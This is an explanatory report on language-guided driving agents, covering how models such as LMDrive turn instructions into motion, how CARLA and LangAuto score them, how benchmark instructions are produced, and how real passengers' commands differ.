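# Instruction-Following Driving Agents and the Gap Between Benchmark Instructions and Real User Commands

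## What is an instruction-following driving agent, and how is it scored?

An instruction-following driving agent is a program that drives a real or simulated car using sensor readings and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "turn left at the next junction". An instruction here means any words that tell the agent what to do, whoever spoke or wrote them. Many recent agents are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take in camera images and text and output motion. Such a model could let passengers direct a car without touching a control and ask for things that no navigation menu offers.

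Researchers mostly test these agents on short, complete, well-formed sentences, but passengers ramble, point, leave out distances and change their minds. Whether an agent that does well in tests can also follow such instructions depends partly on how the words reach its motion planner and partly on what the test scores measure.

### Three routes from words to motion

The planner is the part of a driving system that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. The oldest way to give it a request is a discrete command, a code from a fixed list. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a human drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals, and pressed buttons on the wheel to record the command for each manoeuvre. A network trained on such data learns to predict the driver's action from the camera image and the command. *On Offline Evaluation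 of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) uses the same method with four commands (continue, straight, left and right), each encoded as a list of numbers with a single 1 and the rest 0s.

Such a command can't be phrased badly, but it also can't include a distance, a landmark or a condition. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the rules of a public contest for driving agents, lists six commands and warns that left and right are sometimes ambiguous. When they are, the agent may use the GPS position of the next point on the route.

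In the second approach, the sentence goes directly into the driving model. Software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network processes these together with tokens from the cameras and outputs motion. Everything in the sentence can affect the path, including the distance in "turn left in 200m", an example from NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026). Differences in phrasing that shouldn't matter can also affect the path, because "hang a left" and "execute a left turn" are different inputs and only training can make the network treat them alike.

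The third approach puts a separate language model before the planner to translate the user's instruction. *BEVDriver* (Winter, Azer and Flohr, 2025) describes two systems of this type. In DriveMLM, a language model uses sensor data and the user's instruction to pick a high-level decision, such as "accelerate" or "left_change", which an ordinary planning module carries out. AD-H uses two language models in sequence. The first writes driving commands, and the second turns them into points for the car to drive through. This design lets an engineer inspect the intermediate command, but the planner never receives any part of the request that the command leaves out.

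The agent in *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) can take its directions either as GPS points or as a short phrase like "turn left". The phrase passes through the same tokenizer as any other text, but it carries no more information than a discrete command would. A good driving score with such phrases is therefore evidence only about a very small vocabulary.

### LMDrive, step by step

In *LMDrive*, Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023) built what they believed was the first agent to use a large language model to drive in a live simulation, from sensor data to control. Later agents have outperformed it, but its parts are easy to tell apart. Suppose the instruction is "Turn left at the next intersection".

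The car carries four cameras (front, left, right and rear) and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The first network, a vision encoder, extracts features from the images and lidar points and fuses them into a map of the surroundings seen from above. For every frame it outputs 406 visual tokens: 400 for the map, one for the state of the traffic light, and five that relate to where the car is likely to go next. Shao and colleagues trained this encoder on about three million simulated frames to detect objects, classify traffic lights and predict the car's path, then kept its weights fixed during later training. The encoder doesn't receive the instruction, so the five path tokens carry a forecast of the car's motion made without it.

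An instruction can take from a few seconds to a few minutes to carry out, so the agent keeps a history of up to 40 frames. At 406 tokens per frame, that would be 16,240 tokens, more than the language model can comfortably handle. A small network called a Q-Former compresses each frame to four tokens before it reaches the language model, which reduces the history to 160 tokens. The Q-Former uses four learned queries, each of which produces a weighted summary of the frame's 406 tokens. Another layer then converts the summaries to the format of the language model's word tokens.

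The language model then takes the tokenized instruction and the visual history as one sequence, sometimes with an added notice such as "Watch for walkers up front". Shao and colleagues also kept the language model frozen to preserve its reasoning ability, and trained only the Q-Former and the small adapters around it. They tried five pretrained language models of about seven billion parameters, which reached driving scores between 31.3 and 36.2 out of 100 on long routes. A randomly initialised model of the same size reached 10.7. Pretraining clearly helps, but not necessarily because the model understands the instruction, since a pretrained network may simply be better at processing any kind of sequence.

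At each step, the agent outputs a short series of waypoints, which are positions the car should pass through in the next moments, and a flag for whether it has completed the instruction. Shao and colleagues also labelled misleading instructions, such as an order to change lanes on a single-lane road, as "completed" about one second after they appeared, to teach the agent to drop them. A raised flag can therefore mean either that the agent has carried out the instruction or that it has discarded it.

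In the last step, two standard PID controllers turn the waypoints into control commands. A PID controller compares a desired value with the actual one and corrects in proportion to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. One controller sets the steering to follow the waypoints' heading, and the other sets the throttle and brake to match their speed. Neither receives the instruction, so the instruction can affect the car only by changing the waypoints. The car then moves a little, the sensors deliver a new frame, and the cycle repeats.

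Later agents keep this basic design but change some components. Winter and colleagues removed the ready-made path tokens and let the language model work directly from the map features. Renz and colleagues dropped the lidar and predicted one set of points for the path and another for the speed. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models first generate a written explanation of the driving decision, and a second network then produces the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the second network uses the first one's internal state for both the prompt and the explanation. Alpamayo 1.5 added navigation by text, and the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super outputs 64 waypoints covering 6.4 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) leaves the design of its vision-language model unchanged and adds a separate planning network, which receives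 the navigation instruction through both the prompt and a separate channel.

NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the Alpamayo models as cloud-side teachers that developers use to train smaller models for the vehicle. A score for Alpamayo 2 Super is therefore not yet a score for a model that a passenger would talk to.

### Open loop, closed loop and the CARLA simulator

In an open-loop test, the agent receives sensor data from a real or simulated drive and predicts where the car should go. The tester then measures how far the predicted path is from the one the recorded driver took. The car never follows the predicted path. The test is therefore repeatable and needs few resources, but other vehicles may not react to the agent's choices. In NVIDIA's example, if the agent's car changes lanes, the vehicle alongside may continue along its recorded track.

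In a closed-loop test, what the agent does affects what it sees next. A simulator renders the scene, the agent responds, and the simulator moves the car and renders the scene from the new position. Small errors can accumulate, as they would on a road. If the car drifts half a metre to the right, the next image is rendered from there and may be unlike any in the agent's training data.

Closed-loop tests in this field usually run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released with a stock of streets, buildings and vehicles. Researchers can choose the sensors and the weather. The CARLA Leaderboard contest sets routes through the simulator's towns and adds hazards such as pedestrians, merging traffic and roundabouts. Shao and colleagues adapted it for language in a benchmark named LangAuto, which replaces the codes and target points with sentences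 that ChatGPT helped to vary. LangAuto covers eight towns and groups its routes into those under 150 metres, those from 150 to 500 metres, and those over 500 metres. Routes in the longest group average 636 metres and 20 navigation instructions, or roughly one every 30 metres. The benchmark issues each instruction according to the car's current position, so the agent gets it when it is needed.

NVIDIA's AlpaSim is a newer closed-loop simulator that works with scenes reconstructed from real recordings.

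### The standard measures

Three measures dominate closed-loop testing on CARLA. Route completion, R, is the percentage of the route's length that the agent drove. The infraction score, P, starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. The driving score, D, is their product for a single route:

D = R × P

Under the Leaderboard 1.0 rules, each infraction multiplies P by a fixed factor, as often as it occurs. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the repeated multiplication with a fraction, P = 1 / (1 + S), where S adds up a coefficient for every infraction. Both sets of rules have a few further penalties; the ones that they share with a fixed value are these:

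| Infraction | Factor in version 1.0 | Coefficient in version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

For example, an agent that drives 80% of a route and runs one red light has a penalty factor P of 0.7 under version 1.0, so its driving score is 80 × 0.7 = 56. If it also hits another vehicle, P falls to 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the score falls to 33.6. Under version 2.1, the red light alone gives P = 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71, and a score of about 57.

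CARLA changed the formula because it found that contestants could raise their scores by stopping early. Under the old formula, an agent that has driven half of a route cleanly but would run two red lights in the second half scores 50 if it stops and 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 if it finishes. Under the new formula, finishing earns about 56. Renz and colleagues built an early stop into the version of their agent that they entered in the contest, and they discuss this flaw of the score openly. CARLA advises against comparing scores from version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, with those from version 2.0. LangAuto results use the older multiplicative formula.

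Published tables report averages over many routes, and here a common slip occurs. The mean driving score is not the mean route completion times the mean infraction score. Suppose that an agent finishes one route with P = 0.5, for a score of 50, and covers 20% of another without fault, for a score of 20. The mean driving score is 35. But mean route completion is 60 and the mean infraction score is 0.75, and their product is 45. The general relation is

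mean(R × P) = mean(R) × mean(P) + cov(R, P)

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if the agent drove most cleanly on the routes where it got furthest, and negative if the longer drives collected more infractions. In the example it is −10. Real results go both ways. In the comparison by Winter and colleagues, AD-H on the medium-length routes has a mean completion of 68.0 and a mean infraction score of 0.78, which multiply to 53.0, while its reported driving score is 56.1. For the best version of LMDrive on long routes the product is 37.7 and the reported score 36.2. A reader who multiplies the columns to check a table will therefore find "errors" that are not there.

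Open-loop tests mostly use the average displacement error (ADE). If d₁ is the distance in metres between the first predicted point and the recorded position at that moment, d₂ the same for the second point, and so on up to dₙ, then

ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres give an ADE of 0.3 metres. The final displacement error is just the last distance, 0.5 metres in this example. NVIDIA reports a more lenient variant, minADE₆, in which the model produces six paths and only the closest one counts.

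ADE and the driving score can rank agents differently. Winter and colleagues measured an ADE of 0.09 for both of two LMDrive versions with different language models, but these versions had driving scores of 52.2 and 66.5 on the shortest routes. One version of their own agent had a slightly lower ADE of 0.08. Its driving score was well above that of the better LMDrive version on medium routes but lower on long routes (33.2 against 36.2). The closed-loop runs did not all use the same frame rate and controller settings, so not every gap comes from the models, but the figures give little reason to treat ADE as a proxy for driving performance.

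### Why a good score does not show that the agent followed the instruction

Instructions affect the driving score only through route completion, because the benchmark lays out the route they describe. The formula has no term for the instruction itself. The Leaderboard ends a run when the car strays more than 30 metres from the route, and LangAuto likewise treats straying too far as a violation of the instruction. An agent that takes a wrong turn therefore gets no credit for the rest of the route, which makes route completion a real but coarse check. It misses many other requests. A car that ignores "switch to the left lane" is still within a few metres of where it should be, so its route completion does not fall unless the lane determines the next turn. Ignoring "slow down now" does not lower the score either, provided that no collision follows.

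Even when an agent makes the requested turn, it may not be responding to the instruction. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intersection where turning left and going straight are both safe. An agent that always turns left will satisfy every request to turn left, so it passes half of a balanced set of requests without using the words. In the paper's reconstructed real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 drove without colliding or leaving the road and scored 97.17 on "DrivingScore", which here measures progress along a reference path and is not CARLA's product of R and P. Yet its paired success was zero, because it never carried out both of two opposed instructions from the same starting scene.

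SimLingo had a driving score of 85.07 when given GPS points and 86.08 when given phrases such as "turn left", a difference within the run-to-run variation. Renz and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent can follow instructions, and it may be. But both conditions supplied correct directions, and the scores would also be close wherever the road leaves the agent little choice. A run with the phrase missing or reversed would be a better test. Another of their comparisons suggests that the driving score depends little on skill with language. Special training on varied instructions raised the share of those instructions that the agent's predicted motion satisfied from 28% to 73%, but leaving that training out lowered the driving score only from 85.07 to 84.41.

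A low ADE is even weaker evidence that an agent follows instructions. On the approach to a junction, the paths for "turn left" and "go straight" coincide for a while, and a short prediction may end before they separate. Averaging can also hide an agent's failure to turn. If nine out of ten recorded drivers went straight and the tenth turned, an agent that always predicts straight ahead might be off by 0.1 metres in nine cases and by 5 metres in the tenth, for a mean of only 0.59 metres. With minADE₆, an agent could even spread its six paths over both exits and get credit for whichever one the driver took. ADE also penalises an agent that turns left as asked but does so later or wider than the recorded driver.

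Renz and colleagues point out a deeper problem with recordings. When researchers write the instruction afterwards to fit what the driver did, the images alone may be enough to infer the action. For example, if a car is already braking in a left-turn lane, a network can predict the left turn without the instruction. A network trained on such pairs can reach a low error without using the instructions, and testing it on more pairs of the same kind will not reveal this.

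## Where do the instructions in driving benchmarks come from?

Programs assemble the instructions in driving benchmarks from templates, annotators type them while watching recordings, and language models now write them by the tens of thousands. Almost none come from a passenger in a moving car. Most are canonical instructions, meaning short, complete, well-formed sentences that give the agent everything it needs, though some widely used benchmarks contain no sentences.

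### Benchmarks without sentences

Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, consists of 220 short routes, each built around one driving situation. The agent gets its directions as route points and discrete commands rather than sentences, so the benchmark can't vary how an instruction is worded.

NAVSIM tests planners on recorded real scenes. As Zuo, Li and colleagues describe it in *Vega* (2026), the first version simulates four seconds of driving among vehicles that don't react to the car. It then scores the planner on collisions, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, comfort and progress. The second version adds traffic that reacts, and also scores behavior such as obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane. Neither version scores whether the planner follows an instruction.

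*DriveHierarchy* (2026) is a newer benchmark for vision-language models, which take in images and text. In its 100 closed-loop scenarios, each model receives a front camera image, a view from above and "navigation cues". The score combines route completion, safety and efficiency, so following an instruction can again raise it only indirectly. A planner could rank first on Bench2Drive or NAVSIM without processing a sentence.

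### How Shao and colleagues made LangAuto's instructions

*VLDrive* (2025) still treats LangAuto, Shao and colleagues' language benchmark, as the standard test. LangAuto's language starts from a list of 56 instruction types. Ten are notices, such as "Green light ahead", which warn or inform the agent without asking for a manoeuvre. The other 46 are navigation instructions, of which 25 concern turns, junctions and roundabout exits, and 16 concern following the road, changing lanes, and entering or leaving a highway. The remaining five include "Hit the brakes, stop now" and "Drive freely".

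Shao and colleagues had ChatGPT write eight wordings with the same meaning for each type of instruction, which makes 448 sentence patterns. The wordings vary in tone and length. Some are stiff ("execute a right turn") and others chatty ("no biggie", "piece of cake"). The eight wordings for a right turn after a given distance range from "Right in [x] meters" to "After [x] meters, a right turn is required". All eight contain both the direction and the distance, and all have between four and eight words.

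Twenty of the 46 navigation instruction types contain the placeholder [x], which software fills with a decimal number. A satnav can supply such a figure, but few passengers could. The car's position triggers each instruction, so if traffic delays the car, the next instruction comes later.

LangAuto-Notice, one of two further tracks with harder language, adds a warning from the simulator when a hazard occurs, on average 5.8 times on the longest routes. The warnings cut the agent's collisions with vehicles by about half. But the simulator has exact information about what is on the road, so the track tests whether an agent can use reliable warnings, whereas a nervous passenger may warn too late or about nothing. The training data contained even more warnings, about seven for every clip of 2 to 20 seconds. Shao and colleagues removed them from three quarters of the clips and left at most one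 in each of the rest, so that the agent wouldn't become overcautious.

In LangAuto-Sequential, software merges 10% of the instructions into groups of two or three, such as "Prepare to turn right up ahead" followed by "Proceed along this route". This usefully tests whether the agent can keep track of which part it has finished. Yet in the published examples, each part is a complete sentence that makes sense alone. In speech, the second half of a request often depends on the first, as in "and then left again".

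LangAuto also contains instructions that the agent should refuse. About 5% of the time, the agent receives a misleading instruction that lasts one to two seconds, and it should drive safely until the next correct one arrives. Shao and colleagues generated the misleading instructions from a list of seven road situations, each paired with instructions that don't fit it. Examples include instructions to exit a roundabout where there is none, change lanes in the middle of a turn, and turn left at a T-junction that prohibits it.

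Few driving benchmarks test refusal, so Shao and colleagues deserve credit for doing so, but their test is narrow. The agent can identify each misleading instruction from the road layout alone, so it never has to work out what the passenger meant instead. The instruction also disappears within two seconds whatever the agent does, so an agent that reacted slowly to every instruction could pass without recognising that anything was wrong.

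In the published list, which gives one wording for each type of instruction, the only landmarks in LangAuto's navigation instructions are junctions, roundabouts, highways and traffic lights. The list has no street names, shops or parked cars, no pointing words such as "here", and no instructions that depend on an event, such as a bus moving off. Every turn has a direction, and no instruction includes a hesitation or a retracted request. Shao and colleagues also describe a single set of instructions for their whole framework, including the training clips, so an agent trained on their data will probably see few new sentence patterns in the test.

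### Commands that people typed while watching a recording

People who type freely produce much less tidy language. For *Talk2Car*, Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues (2019) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers wrote commands for videos from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Each worker watched a whole 20-second video from the front camera and went back to any moment that seemed interesting, then selected an object already marked in the nuScenes data and typed a command that referred to it. Workers could write any command that a car could respond to by following some path. Two reviewers checked each command.

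The resulting 11,959 commands average 11 words, and many contain information the car doesn't need. One worker said "My friend is getting out of the car" before asking to stop. Another said that a woman on the pavement "might want a lift", but put her on the right when she was on the left. Deruyttere and colleagues kept that command because it reflects mistakes people really make.

Talk2Car, however, tests whether a model can find the object that a command refers to, not whether it can drive. The model draws a box around the object, and the answer counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is more than half of the area they cover together. The dataset has no path for the car to follow and no dialogue for unclear commands.

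Deruyttere and colleagues also checked whether models needed the commands. When they blanked out the text, one model found the right object in 40.4% of cases, up from 38.7% with the text. Another model's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 21.7%. They concluded that information about the whole image contains a bias that a model can learn, probably because workers tend to pick the same kinds of objects in the same parts of the picture. A dataset with naturally worded commands may therefore not test whether models use them.

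*doScenes* (Roy, Perisetla and colleagues, 2024) used the same recordings but tied the language to what the car did. In what the paper calls the taxi test, annotators watched each clip, imagined riding through the scene in a taxi, and wrote down what they would have had to tell the driver to produce the car's motion. They could leave the field blank if the driver would have done the same unprompted, for example by waiting at a red light, and they could write several instructions for one clip. Tags record whether an instruction refers to a fixed object ("stop at the blue sign") or a moving one ("follow the white van").

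doScenes contains 3,924 annotations by six annotators, according to *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning...* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026), though the original paper mentions five annotators. About 64% of the annotations refer to no object in the scene. Only 1,423 (36%) contain an instruction that clearly matches the car's path. The rest belong to situations in which no instruction should alter the plan, so only the 1,423 can test instruction-following.

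The taxi test is sensible because it makes annotators write requests instead of descriptions, but they still write with knowledge of what they have just watched. One label in doScenes is "Turn left, then slow down and turn slightly right to avoid road obstruction." The annotator knew about the obstruction and how the driver got around it. A passenger speaking before the left turn might not have been able to see the obstruction yet.

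Roy and colleagues call their labels "only a proxy for a true signal", because the annotators imagined what someone would have said to produce the drive. They want future datasets to pair real instructions with the actions that followed. They also warn that the labels mostly cover where the car should go and seldom how fast or in what style it should drive.

A contest in 2026 used the dataset to test path prediction. The organisers' page, Mi3 Lab's *doScenes challenge*, describes the instructions as "privileged information", which is accurate, since the people who wrote them had seen the path that contestants must predict. The instructions did not improve the published baseline, whose average displacement error was 2.929 metres with them and 2.879 without, after the organisers had removed the worst 2.5% of scenes.

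### Drive4C and InstructScene

Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues (2025) returned to closed-loop testing in *Drive4C*. They argued that a single overall score doesn't show why a model fails, so they split language-guided driving into semantic, spatial, temporal and physical understanding. The model first answers questions about a scenario and then carries out driving instructions. Current models did well on semantic understanding and on anticipating what would happen next, but struggled with spatial, temporal and physical understanding. They derived the four capabilities from what human drivers must be able to do, which is a good basis for diagnosing a driver but doesn't show how passengers phrase instructions.

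InstructScene, the dataset behind the driving model Vega, is far larger than any set of instructions typed by people. Zuo and colleagues used the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B to write instructions for 85,109 training scenes and 12,144 test scenes from NAVSIM. For each scene, it received 14 front-camera frames taken half a second apart. The first four show the past and present, and the other ten show the next five seconds.

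The model first described the scene and what the car did next, then wrote a concise instruction that would lead a driving agent to do the same. Because such models are poor at judging the car's own motion from images, Zuo and colleagues also gave it short texts that a program derived from the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn.

The instruction for a test scene therefore contains information about the same seconds that the agent must plan. NAVSIM does not score instruction-following, and an accurate hint about what the recorded driver did next could raise the score by itself. So Vega's strong NAVSIM results do not show robust instruction-following, although Zuo and colleagues argue that they suggest it. The paper's better evidence is a set of illustrated scenes in which Vega plans different paths for different instructions.

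Describing completed drives also limits which instructions a benchmark can include. Zuo and colleagues motivate their work with a passenger in a hurry, who wants to overtake the car in front and catch the next green light. Their method can produce that request only for scenes in which the recorded driver did overtake. If a driver refused, misunderstood or abandoned a request, it can't be reconstructed, because the recording doesn't show the requested manoeuvre being completed.

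### Instructions given before the action and labels written after it

The writers of these instructions differed in what they knew about the drive:

| Instructions | Writer | What the writer knew |
|---|---|---|
| LangAuto test | Software, using ChatGPT's wordings | The route and the car's position, but not what the agent will do |
| LMDrive training clips | Software, using ChatGPT's wordings | The completed drive of a rule-based expert |
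| Talk2Car | Mechanical Turk workers | The whole video, though the command need not match the drive |
| doScenes | Six annotators | The whole clip, whose motion the label must explain |
| InstructScene | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, helped by rules | Four frames up to the present and ten from the future |

Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, call an instruction prospective if someone gave it before the manoeuvre, and retrospective if someone wrote it after seeing the manoeuvre. The two kinds look identical in a training file, where each is a set of images, a sentence and a path, but Martinez-Sanchez and Greer argue that the sentence and the path are connected differently in each.

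Let S be the situation just before the instruction, A the path that the driver then took, and L′ a label that someone wrote afterwards. Two statements hold for the recorded drive:

P(A | do(L′ = ℓ′), S) = P(A | S)

P(A | L′ = ℓ′, S) ≠ P(A | S), in general

The "do" in the first line means that someone sets the label to ℓ′ by hand. The drive is already over, so this doesn't change the probabilities of the different paths. In the second line, the label is read rather than changed, and it is informative about the path because the annotator saw the path.

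Suppose 100 recorded drivers came to the same kind of junction, where 60 went straight and 40 turned left, and annotators then labelled each clip correctly. Every driver in the clips labelled "turn left" turned left, so reading that label raises the probability of a left turn from 0.4 to 1. The labels predict the drivers' actions perfectly but did not cause them, since 40 drivers would still have turned left if someone changed all 100 labels to "go straight".

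A prospective instruction, L, can affect the drive because it is given beforehand. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer claim no more than that. The driver may have known the destination and been about to turn left anyway, in which case the instruction and the turn have a common cause. To estimate an instruction's effect directly from recordings, a researcher would have to account for all such causes. Each instruction would also need some chance of being given in each situation, which is rarely true when passengers ask only for the turns on their own route.

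Retrospective labels can still teach a model to respond to new instructions, even though they did not cause the original drive. Robotics researchers have long trained robots on goals assigned to a movement after it was over, and Martinez-Sanchez and Greer say that such methods need not produce bad policies. The concern, which Renz and colleagues raised, is that a model may not learn to use the words when it can already infer the manoeuvre from the images.

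Labels written after the drive also have no natural delivery time, so the dataset's creators have to choose one. In LMDrive's training data, the clip for a left turn and its label, "Hang a left at the next crossroads", both start at the frame where the expert began to turn. Navigation apps give directions much earlier. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer replayed 48 routes through three apps, and the median first prompt came between 25 seconds (Google Maps) and 42 seconds (Apple Maps) before the manoeuvre. The driving models they tested predict only 3 to 6.4 seconds of motion. For most of the time after "turn left", a model should therefore carry on and remember the instruction, which it can't practise on labels that start when the turn does.

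Whether prospective instructions train better agents is still unknown. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded drives with spoken directions from Google Maps and from a passenger, and four people later annotated the videos. The two sets of instructions can therefore be compared with the scene and path held fixed, so that only the language differs. They plan to fine-tune identical copies of a model on the same videos, with the same number of samples and amount of compute, varying only who wrote the instructions and when. One copy would train without any instructions. They also suggest showing annotators a video that stops at the moment of the original instruction and asking whether each label could have been justified without seeing the rest.

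As of November 2026, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer had not yet run these comparisons. The results may be hard to interpret, because annotators and passengers phrase things differently, and a gap between the trained models could come from style instead of timing. The researchers therefore plan to measure how closely each set of training instructions resembles the passenger's wording.

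## What do people say when they direct a car?

Researchers have published only a few recordings of people telling a car where to go. Two studies conducted on real streets include useful counts. In one, Intel recorded 30 passengers talking to a car they treated as self-driving. The other, from 2026, recorded one passenger whose directions can be compared with a navigation app's for the same turns.

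### Thirty passengers and a hidden agent

*Natural Language Interactions in Autonomous Vehicles* (Okur, Kumar et al., 2019) describes 20 rides through Richmond, British Columbia, each about an hour or longer. Fifteen women and fifteen men took part, alone in ten of the rides and in pairs in the other ten. They sat in the back, and a translucent screen that muffled sound separated them from a human driver and a second person who played AMIE, the car's talking agent. This was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person does the machine's work so that participants can speak freely to a machine that hasn't been built yet.

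A "Game Master" gave the passengers tasks for a scavenger hunt by phone. To complete them, they had to tell the car about destinations, new routes and places to park. Okur, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Understanding of Passenger Intents for In-Cabin Conversational Agents*, count 10,590 utterances in the recordings, of which 1,331 contained a command to the agent. A car that listens all the time would therefore have to pick out roughly one utterance in eight. Three annotators sorted the commands by what the passenger wanted:

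| What the passenger wanted | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Set or change the route, including turn-by-turn directions | 507 | 38% |
| Set or change the destination | 311 | 23% |
| Park | 151 | 11% |
| Open a door | 136 | 10% |
| Go faster | 73 | 5% |
| Other, such as music or air conditioning | 51 | 4% |
| Go slower | 41 | 3% |
| Pull over | 34 | 3% |
| Stop | 27 | 2% |

The count combines single turns with larger changes of route, so it doesn't show how often people say something like "turn left". But many of the requests are of a kind that driving benchmarks leave out. Almost a quarter concern a destination, while LangAuto's instructions name no streets or shops.

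A larger version of this dataset combines the recorded commands with written ones. Okur and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk write more commands of the same kind, which raised the total to 3,418. Passengers spoke only 27 of the 317 commands to stop. The larger set also has 281 requests to be dropped off, a category that doesn't appear in the passengers' counts.

The annotators also labelled individual words. An "intent keyword" names the action, such as "go" or "reroute", and a "slot" is a detail such as a location or a direction. Of the 12,546 words in the passengers' commands, 6,512 (52%) were neither, including "please", "okay" and "could", sounds like "uh" and "um", broken-off words and punctuation marks. The rest were 2,007 intent keywords and slot words for locations (1,969), positions or directions (1,131), people (404), time (246), gestures or gaze (167) and objects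 (110).

An unlabelled word can still matter, as "don't" could fall outside every category and yet reverse a request. But a model that treats all words alike has to find the request among many other words. Typed commands contain a smaller share of unlabelled words. Only 41% of the Mechanical Turk workers' words had no label, based on subtracting the passengers' words from the larger dataset. The mix of requests also differed, so typing may not explain the whole gap.

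Passengers rarely repeated a command word for word. An earlier paper, *Conversational Intent Understanding for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Okur, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), counts 1,260 unique commands. If that count covers the same 1,331 commands, about 95% of them were unique. LangAuto, by contrast, reuses a fixed set of sentence patterns.

The passengers also talked with the agent, which asked questions when a command was unclear. *Utterance-level Intent Recognition from Keywords* (Chen, Huang and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2020) reports 744 questions and 2,039 responses, including confirmations, repetitions and cancellations, in the same recordings. It gives 1,466 commands instead of 1,331 and doesn't explain the difference. One of its sample commands, "Reroute to three six seven one", is short and well formed, but an agent would need a map and some context to know what the number refers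 to. Another, "you please go to that destination", makes sense only if the agent remembers which destination it was discussing with the passenger.

These proportions all depend on the game, a scavenger hunt, which produces new destinations far more often than a ride to work does. Passengers also had to get in and out of the car repeatedly, which probably explains the 136 requests to open a door. The kinds of wording should carry over to ordinary rides better than the frequencies.

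### A passenger and Google Maps on the same 87 manoeuvres

For *Instructions Before Actions*, Martinez-Sanchez and Greer recorded 28 drives, 62 minutes in all, in which a passenger directed a human driver. Google Maps ran at the same time with its sound off, and the researchers logged its prompts. The passenger gave 135 instructions, about one every 28 seconds, and the app produced 161 prompts. Both announced 87 of the same manoeuvres, so the two can be compared on identical turns:

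| Share of the 87 manoeuvres for which the directions included | Passenger | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|
| A road name | 1.1% | 93.1% |
| A distance | 0% | 34.5% |
| A fixed object, such as a stop sign | 52.9% | 67.8% |
| A pointing word, such as "here" or "now" | 43.7% | 1.1% |
| An instruction to continue or follow the road | 36.8% | 1.1% |
| None of the eight kinds of content found in app prompts | 20.7% | 0% |

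The passenger named a road for one of the 87 manoeuvres, while the app named one for 81. The passenger never gave a distance, although many of LangAuto's instructions include one. For 38 manoeuvres the passenger used a word like "here", which indicates where to turn only if the listener knows when the passenger said it.

The last row of the table covers 18 manoeuvres for which the passenger mentioned none of the eight kinds of content: the turn itself, a road name, a distance, a fixed object, a lane, a traffic light, the name of a place or a compass direction. A human driver could still follow these directions, presumably with help from the road, when the passenger spoke and what had come before.

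The passenger worded instructions differently from the app but gave them at nearly the same time. The passenger's first instruction came a median of 22.8 seconds, or 176 metres, before the end of the manoeuvre, and the app's came a median of 24.7 seconds, or 196 metres, before it. Compared manoeuvre by manoeuvre, their timing differed by a median of 0.3 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.0 seconds.

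Google Maps was a fairly typical standard of comparison. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer also compared its prompts with those of Apple Maps and Waze on 170 manoeuvres that all three apps announced in replayed routes. Every app named the road, and gave the turn, for more than 90% of them. Other details varied more. Waze included a distance for 79%, against 48% for each of the other two, and mentioned a fixed object for 38%, against 65% for Apple and 67% for Google. Apple referred to traffic lights for 17% of manoeuvres and Waze for fewer than 1%. The choice of app therefore affects which details a model is trained on, but none of the three provides many examples of commands like "turn in here".

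The comparison's main weakness is that it covers only one passenger in one city. The 87 manoeuvres reliably show how this person spoke, but not how much passengers differ. Someone who knows the area well may use more street names, and someone reading directions from a phone may repeat the distances it gives. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer acknowledge this limit. They also used the recordings to test driving models.

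The AMIE recordings suggest that the frequency of pointing words may vary a great deal. Okur and colleagues' label for gesture and gaze covers expressions such as "this", "that" and "over there", and annotators applied it to 167 words. Even if each came from a different command, only 12.5% of the commands would contain one, compared with 43.7% for the single passenger, though the two studies didn't count the same words, and one counted commands while the other counted manoeuvres. The listener may also affect the frequency, since AMIE's passengers spoke to what appeared to be a machine and often asked for destinations, whereas the other passenger guided a human driver from turn to turn.

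### Robotaxi riders have had little chance to give directions

Robotaxis would be the obvious place to collect more of this speech, but no public set of their riders' driving commands seems to exist. Current services also give riders few reasons to give them. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* that riders in some of Waymo's cars can ask Google's Gemini assistant to pull over, change the temperature or describe a building. Gemini can't control the car's movement or route and has no access to real-time driving data.

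Interviews offer indirect evidence. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng et al., 2026) includes interview questions about whether riders ever wanted to change the route or drop-off point during a ride, and what they would normally tell a human driver at pick-up. Such answers can show which requests a car should support, but they are less useful for wording, because people remember what they wanted better than how they would have worded it.

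Recordings from today's robotaxis might also be misleading. People learn what a machine can do and stop asking for anything else, so a log from a car that can only pull over on request would contain many requests to pull over and few to turn left.

### How user commands vary

User commands, the instructions passengers give in their own words, differ from canonical instructions in several ways. There are reliable counts for some of these differences, but others appear only in typed or staged examples.

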